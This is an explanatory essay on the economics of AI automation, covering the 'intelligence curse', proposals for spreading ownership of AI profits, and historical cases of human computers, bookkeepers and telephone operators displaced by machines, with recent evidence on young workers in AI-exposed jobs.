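Economists use "resource curse" to mean the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. One cause is that a government that gets its money from oil gains little by educating people, because it doesn't need to tax their work. By analogy, Drago and Laine define the intelligence curse as states and companies losing any incentive to invest in people once AI does the work.

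Today, a government that builds schools gets more productive taxpayers, and a company that offers parental leave gets better staff. If machines produced nearly everything, neither would get much in return. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken the incentive to invest in people more than oil does. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and they still need people to drill for it, guard it and run the ministries. AI wouldn't run out, and it could eventually do those jobs as well.

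They give the same answer to the claim that parents will always want human teachers. Parents may well want them, but the state would have less reason to fund schools, and parents without wages couldn't pay.

They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If rich countries came to rely as heavily on taxing AI companies and the firms that use AI, the curse would be under way.

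### Whether governments would abandon people

Oil states have treated their citizens very differently. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of some oil monarchies to their rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine don't find this reassuring, because AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that fear, and a ruler can take back what he has given.

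Norway is a more hopeful example. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each citizen. Spending 3% of that each year could pay everyone about $9,000. Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, and another study that Drago and Laine cite suggests that this matters. Most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

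Democracies also spend heavily on people who produce little that a government can tax. The clearest case is pensioners, who can vote. Drago and Laine accept that power depends on votes as well as money, so even by their own account, their prediction isn't inevitable. The danger is greatest where votes have little influence now, or where a government could use AI to reduce their influence. Votes also don't help people in other countries, since a voter in Nigeria has no say in how the United States spends the taxes it collects from AI companies.

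A different reply is that people can live well without wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse, possibly below what a person needs to survive. They still expect most people to be much better off because of other income, such as investment returns. The three founded a company that sells automation, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Drago and Laine quote Barnett's forecast of a one-in-three chance that wages would fall below subsistence before 2045.

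Someone with $100,000 invested at 5% receives $5,000 a year. If prices fall to a tenth of their current level, that $5,000 will buy what $50,000 buys now. But the price of land may not fall at all, and somebody with no savings receives no investment income, however low prices go. The reply works for people who already own something, or whose government gives them a share.

Trammell and Patel have argued that if labour's share of income goes to zero, a global progressive tax on capital is "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht points out that this claim involves many separate questions, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, how much returns on investments differ and who really pays a tax. Wear matters because if a machine earns $100 a year and its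 owner has to spend $60 replacing worn parts, only $40 is left to spend or tax.

### Ways to spread ownership

Drago and Laine propose three lines of work, which they call avert, diffuse and democratize. The first is to protect the world against AI-assisted attacks and accidents, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They fear that a catastrophe would lead governments to put all advanced AI under one authority, which would then control most of the economy.

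To diffuse AI, they want developers to build tools that make workers more useful, and later AI agents that each work for one person and earn that person income. They admit that such tools can only delay workers being replaced, but think the delay would give more people time to acquire skills, data and property. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. Competition could undo much of this, since a firm that keeps people in a process loses business once rivals can do the same work faster without them.

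To democratize institutions, they recommend campaign finance reform, stronger laws against corruption, and courts and legislatures that can keep pace with AI. They also suggest a public fund that would own stakes in highly automated companies and pay citizens directly.

Imas also prefers ownership to monthly payments. With a basic income, he told Patel, people who can't earn a living would depend on whoever held office. If the government gave them shares instead, they would have property rights. Those rights would offer some protection, but a government that can cancel a payment can also tax or seize shares. Shares also take years to produce much income. A negative income tax, which tops up low earnings, could help as soon as it became law.

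The government would also have to decide which shares to hand out. Anthropic might fail while an obscure robotics firm comes to dominate the economy. Trammell suggests using a broad tax, such as one on consumption, to buy shares across the market, so that the state doesn't have to predict which companies will succeed or seize particular ones. He estimates that, excluding the smallest companies, privately held firms make up well under 20% of total company value, so ordinary investors can already buy most of the market. But many households have most of their wealth in their home, which may gain little from AI.

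There might also be little to share at first. If an AI that costs $95,000 a year replaces a worker who earned $100,000, the firm saves only $5,000, far too little to make up for the lost wage. Trammell thinks this period would be short, because technology that could replace so many workers would probably also make the economy grow quickly. If AI prices fell fivefold a year, the AI's annual cost would drop to $19,000 after one year, though the worker could lose a home in the meantime.

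Poorer countries have less time to prepare and less to invest. Many grew by making goods for rich countries, which may soon make those goods at home with machines. Trammell advises poorer countries to start buying shares in the world's AI supply chain now, either through a national fund or by helping citizens invest. An ordinary index fund may be enough if AI turns out like electricity, whose benefits went mostly to the people and firms that used it. If the profits stay with a few AI companies, as they did with social media platforms, a country such as Nigeria would need shares in those companies in particular.

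## What happened when earlier kinds of mental work became cheap

Calculation, bookkeeping and connecting telephone calls each employed many people before machines took over most of the work. These jobs are a better guide to the labour market than chess and Go, where organisers protect human players by banning computers. Enough time has passed to see how cheap the work became, what employers wanted instead, and what happened to the workers.

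### Calculation

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person who calculated for a living. Grier (2001), in *The Human Computer and the Birth of the Information Age*, traces the occupation to 1758, when three people in Paris spent nearly five months calculating the return date of Halley's comet and missed it by 31 days.

In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony began producing a set of about 200,000 logarithms to at least 14 decimal places, meant to advertise the new metric system. He had read Adam Smith's account of a pin factory, where each worker performs one small step, and decided to make logarithms the same way. *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (Daston, 2017) describes his three groups of workers. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight people with mathematical training turned the formulas into instructions,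 and 70 or 80 others only added and subtracted.

The method relied on differences between neighbouring numbers. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and these differences go up by 2 each time. Someone who can't multiply can still find the next square by adding 2 to 7 to get 9, then adding 9 to 16 to get 25. Logarithms follow a more complicated pattern, but the method works over short stretches of a table if a mathematician supplies the starting values.

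Most of Prony's adders had been servants of the aristocracy. He noticed that the least intelligent made the fewest mistakes, and the English mathematician Charles Babbage concluded that a machine could do their work. Babbage claimed that his Difference Engine, which he never completed, would have cut Prony's staff from 96 to 12, about the number in the two upper groups.

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, put the cost of calculation on one scale from 1850 to 2006. His unit is roughly what a person can calculate by hand in a second, so a million units would take 278 hours. The table gives the cost of that much calculation in working time, meaning how long someone would have to work to pay for it:

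| Period | Working time needed to pay for 278 hours of hand calculation |
|---|---|
| By hand | 278 hours |
| 1900–1939 | 31 hours |
| 1940s | 3 hours |
| 1950s | 4 minutes |
| 1960s | 10 seconds |
| 2000–2006 | 30 billionths of a second |

Before the 1940s, calculation improved by only about 3% a year, probably no faster than the rest of the economy. Improvement sped up sharply around 1944. The price of calculation fell fastest between the 1980s and the 1990s, when it more than halved every year. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost was still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s. The price of a fixed level of AI capability has been falling about 5- to 10-fold a year, faster than the price of calculation fell in any period Nordhaus studied.

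For a long time, faster calculation didn't reduce the number of human computers. In 1909 Burroughs, which sold adding machines, reported that a clerk with a machine could add a column of figures in a sixth of the usual time. But armies, insurers and observatories kept finding more to calculate, and the occupation was largest during the Second World War.

The machines did change who did the work. Britain's Nautical Almanac Office, which produced a book of tables for navigators, adopted them around 1930. It had been paying retired staff, clergymen and teachers to calculate at home with logarithms, and it replaced many of them with lower-paid young women who operated machines in an office. Before the change, a Mr Doaken could be told to "do the Moon Transit" and would deliver the results four or five months later. With machines, the same job took six or seven people and more than a hundred sets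 of instructions. Planning took up 20% to 30% of the work, but the total cost fell by at least 20%.

Daston argues that the important people became those who, like Prony's middle group, could break a problem into steps for others to follow. The Mathematical Tables Project, a job-creation scheme that began in New York in 1938, was organised in much the same way. It had about 450 staff at its height, according to NIST's *Prehistory*. Most could only add, and just one or two did division. Gertrude Blanch, who led the planning, had a doctorate in mathematics but had been unable to find work as a mathematician.

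Electronic computers replaced human computers, the people who did calculations for a living, within about two decades. By the 1960s the machines did nearly all large calculations, according to The Christian Science Monitor's review of Grier's book on the subject. Grier says that human computers moved to other jobs, such as operating the machines or checking programs by recalculating the results. The US Army chose the first programmers of ENIAC, an early electronic computer, from its human computers.

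Like Blanch's job, programming means writing steps that can be followed without understanding their purpose, and it now employs millions of people. But most of her staff had never learned to plan a calculation, so they lacked the skill that was newly in demand. Nobody has followed enough of them through the records to say how they fared on average.

### Bookkeeping and warehouse work

Suppose a baker in 1975 wants to know how a rise in the price of flour will affect next year's profits. Her bookkeeper has to recalculate the cost of every product, then twelve monthly totals, then the tax. VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet program, came out in 1979 and could redo these calculations as soon as she typed in the new price. Accounting software later automated much of the recording and adding.

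Asking "what if" became almost effortless, and people asked it far more often. The radio programme *Planet Money* calculated in 2015 that the United States had lost about 400,000 bookkeeping and accounting clerks since 1980 and gained about 600,000 accountants. The new accountants weren't necessarily former clerks, since an accountant usually needs a degree.

Computers also took over routine tasks from clerks who keep track of stock in warehouses, with very different results. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare the two occupations:

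| | Accounting clerks, 1980 | Accounting clerks, 2018 | Inventory clerks, 1980 | Inventory clerks, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |
| Typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Their explanation is that an occupation combines easy and hard tasks, and expertise earns higher pay because people without it can't do the job. Software took over accounting clerks' simpler entries and left them with problems that needed training to solve, so fewer people qualified and pay rose. In warehouses, it took over the harder tasks, such as calculating prices and checking stock against the records. That left mostly counting, weighing and shelving, which almost anyone could do, so more people entered the occupation and pay fell.

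Autor and Thompson studied how pay and employment changed in 303 American occupations as those occupations lost or gained easy and hard tasks. They identified lost and new tasks by comparing official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. Instead of judging each task's difficulty themselves, they measured how specialised the words in its description were. Relative to other occupations, those that lost easy tasks or gained hard ones tended to have rising pay and falling employment. Those that lost hard tasks or gained easy ones tended to have falling pay and rising employment. Separately from difficulty, occupations that gained tasks overall also gained workers.

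The number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because firms need only so much bookkeeping. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that this explanation is plausible, but their model excludes it by assuming that when an occupation's work gets cheaper, customers buy so much more of it that total spending rises. Hourly pay per accounting clerk rose, but multiplying it by the number of clerks gives a total of about $21 million per hour in 1980 and $20 million in 2018. For inventory clerks, the total more than doubled even though pay per clerk fell.

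### Telephone operators

In 1920, callers in most American cities had to ask an operator to connect them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. About 4% of young, white, American-born working women were operators at any one time. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so perhaps 15% of the women born around 1900 did the job at some point. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer.

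AT&T began introducing dial telephones around 1920, because the number of possible connections was growing much faster than the number of customers. After two or three years of preparation, a city could switch to dialling in a few minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used newspapers and company records to find when hundreds of cities switched, then compared them with similar cities that still had operators. In the cities that switched, the number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% almost immediately.

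Dialling didn't make telephone service cheaper for callers. Telephone companies often used the cost of the new equipment to justify higher charges, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. Operators still handled long-distance calls, emergencies and enquiries, which took more experience. Much as in bookkeeping, the job lost its easiest work, which was how beginners had got in. In 1920 more than two-thirds of operators in the telephone industry were young white American-born women, and by 1940 only 28% were. The total number of operators still grew until 1930 because the network was expanding.

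Women often changed their names when they married, which makes them hard to follow from one census to the next. Feigenbaum and Gross got round this with family trees that people had put online, and traced more than 27,000 operators for ten years. They compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. Operators whose city had changed to dialling did worse than other operators in several ways:

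- They were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators ten years later.
- Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all.
- Those still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

A government survey of 78 women who had lost operator jobs found a year later that 18 had returned to the telephone company and 33 had found jobs elsewhere, many at lower pay. The other 27 had done neither.

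Women who reached working age after the change did better. Their overall employment rate was almost the same as it would have been with operators still in place. Among young women with jobs, the mix of occupations changed like this:

| Occupation | Change in share of young working women (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.51 |
| Restaurant work | +0.81 |
| Typing and secretarial work | +0.52 |
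| Beauty parlour work | +0.12 |
| Operating office machines | +0.05 |

Secretarial jobs paid about as well as switchboard jobs, but restaurant jobs paid less, and the youngest women were the most likely to end up in them. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that hadn't employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for the workers who had become available.

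The shares in the table have to add up, so they show where working women went but not whether everyone found work. The best estimate is that the employment rate changed by 0.03 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.8 to +0.9. The loss of operator jobs equaled 0.66 points on the same scale, so these data alone can't rule out that employment fell by the full number of jobs lost. Similar results from larger cities make that less likely. But employment did fall after the change to dialling in cities where the Great Depression began most severely.

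Feigenbaum and Gross report in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* that entry-level jobs had not gone for good, contrary to what many people believed at the time, though automation hurt the women who were already telephone operators.

### What would be different with AGI

In each of these cases, machines took over a narrow skill and left related work to people. Machines came to do the kind of addition Prony's workers had done, but people still had to plan the calculations. Dial telephones replaced operators but not typists. AGI would do the planning and typing too, and would be able to learn any new jobs that appeared.

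This has begun to happen with calculation. In the physics test described earlier, GPT-6 Astra planned and carried out each calculation, which was the work of Prony's two lower groups. Researchers still had to choose a problem worth solving, and Prony's project shows why that choice matters. His staff worked for nearly six years on tables that nobody published in full and few people used, and better arithmetic would only have produced them sooner.

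Autor and Thompson's theory assumes that workers in an occupation must still do whatever tasks the machine leaves. If software does the easy half of a job, the remaining workers may earn more. If it does the hard half, more people can do what is left. AGI would break the assumption by doing both halves, so the theory could not predict workers' pay.

People did not always move to broader mental work either. Restaurants absorbed more of the young women who might have become telephone operators than offices did. Waiting tables takes physical work and contact with customers, so it would probably outlast typing once machines could do office work. It also fits the idea that spending will shift to services people want from other people. But the restaurants' customers still had wages from other jobs.

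The speed of automation also matters. Dialling took almost 60 years to reach the whole Bell telephone network, which gave young people time to choose other work. A model that has learned a job can do it wherever there are chips to run it.

### Ricardo and the jobs nobody foresaw

Economists have often failed to imagine what people would do next. David Ricardo, a founder of economics, had believed that machinery benefited everyone, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* arguing that it could harm workers.

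His example is a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on wages and whose workers produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessities. One year he has half of them build a machine instead. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and £7,500 worth of necessities. After taking his usual £2,000 for himself, he has only £5,500 left for wages. His profit is the same as before, but he can now employ fewer than half of his workers.

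Ricardo thought that cheaper goods would help capitalists save more and eventually rehire some of the workers machines had displaced. He was right that machines could ruin particular trades. Hand-loom weavers' earnings collapsed, and British wages overall rose slowly for decades. But later in the nineteenth century wages rose strongly while the number of jobs kept growing, many of them in occupations that hardly existed when Ricardo wrote, such as railway clerk and telegraph operator. Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. So our inability to name the jobs that will follow AGI is only weak evidence that there won't be any.

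However, Ricardo also wrote, in an 1821 letter to the economist John Ramsay McCulloch, that if machinery could do all the work that people did, there would be no demand for labour, and only people who owned or could hire machines would be able to consume anything. The history of the next two centuries doesn't refute this, because machines have not come close to doing all the work that people do.

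MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, which summarises a 2026 paper by Autor and others, explains that new work has also paid well because it creates demand for expertise few people have yet, so those who have it can charge more. That scarcity may not last with AGI, because the first machine to acquire the expertise could share it with all the others.

Suppose a new occupation takes a person two years to learn, and a machine can initially do it for ten times the human wage. If the machine's price falls fivefold a year, it will match that wage before the first trainees finish. People could still find work by accepting less than the machine costs, as in Restrepo's model, but the wage they could ask for would keep falling with its price. New occupations would then have to appear faster than people could train for them, or consist of work customers don't want a machine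 to do.

### Employment in occupations exposed to AI

So far, the evidence on jobs comes mostly from AI well short of AGI. The clearest sign of an effect is still the relative fall in employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among the youngest workers in exposed occupations, using American payroll records up to 2025. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held up. The fall remained when the researchers compared jobs within the same firm, so struggling firms that happened to employ many exposed workers can't be the whole explanation. Pay hardly changed.

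Other studies found little or nothing:

- In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. Workers said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time, but the 2025 study found no clear effect on their earnings or hours.
- The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived.
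- In March 2026, economists at Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, though there were tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into those occupations.

These findings can all be true. A drop in hiring among people in their early twenties barely affects national totals, and someone who never gets a first job in an occupation isn't counted among that occupation's unemployed. It is harder to say how much of the drop AI caused, because interest rates rose quickly in 2022 and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

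If AI is the cause, the pattern looks more like what happened to bookkeepers than what happened to telephone operators. Experienced workers have kept their jobs while beginners struggle to get hired, as one would expect when software takes the easier tasks. At the telephone companies, by contrast, older operators suffered most. Autor and Thompson's theory also predicts higher pay for the experienced workers, but the payroll data haven't shown this.

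Researchers could see what had happened to the operators only by comparing censuses a decade apart, and ChatGPT is only four years old. The jobs young people take instead may be a better early sign than the number who can't get the jobs they would once have taken. A woman who couldn't become an operator in 1925 could learn to type, and dial telephones didn't make typists less useful. A young programmer who can't find work today might try customer service or office administration, but AI can do much of that work too. If employment in those jobs also falls, young people will find it much harder to move into other work as the women who would have become operators did.
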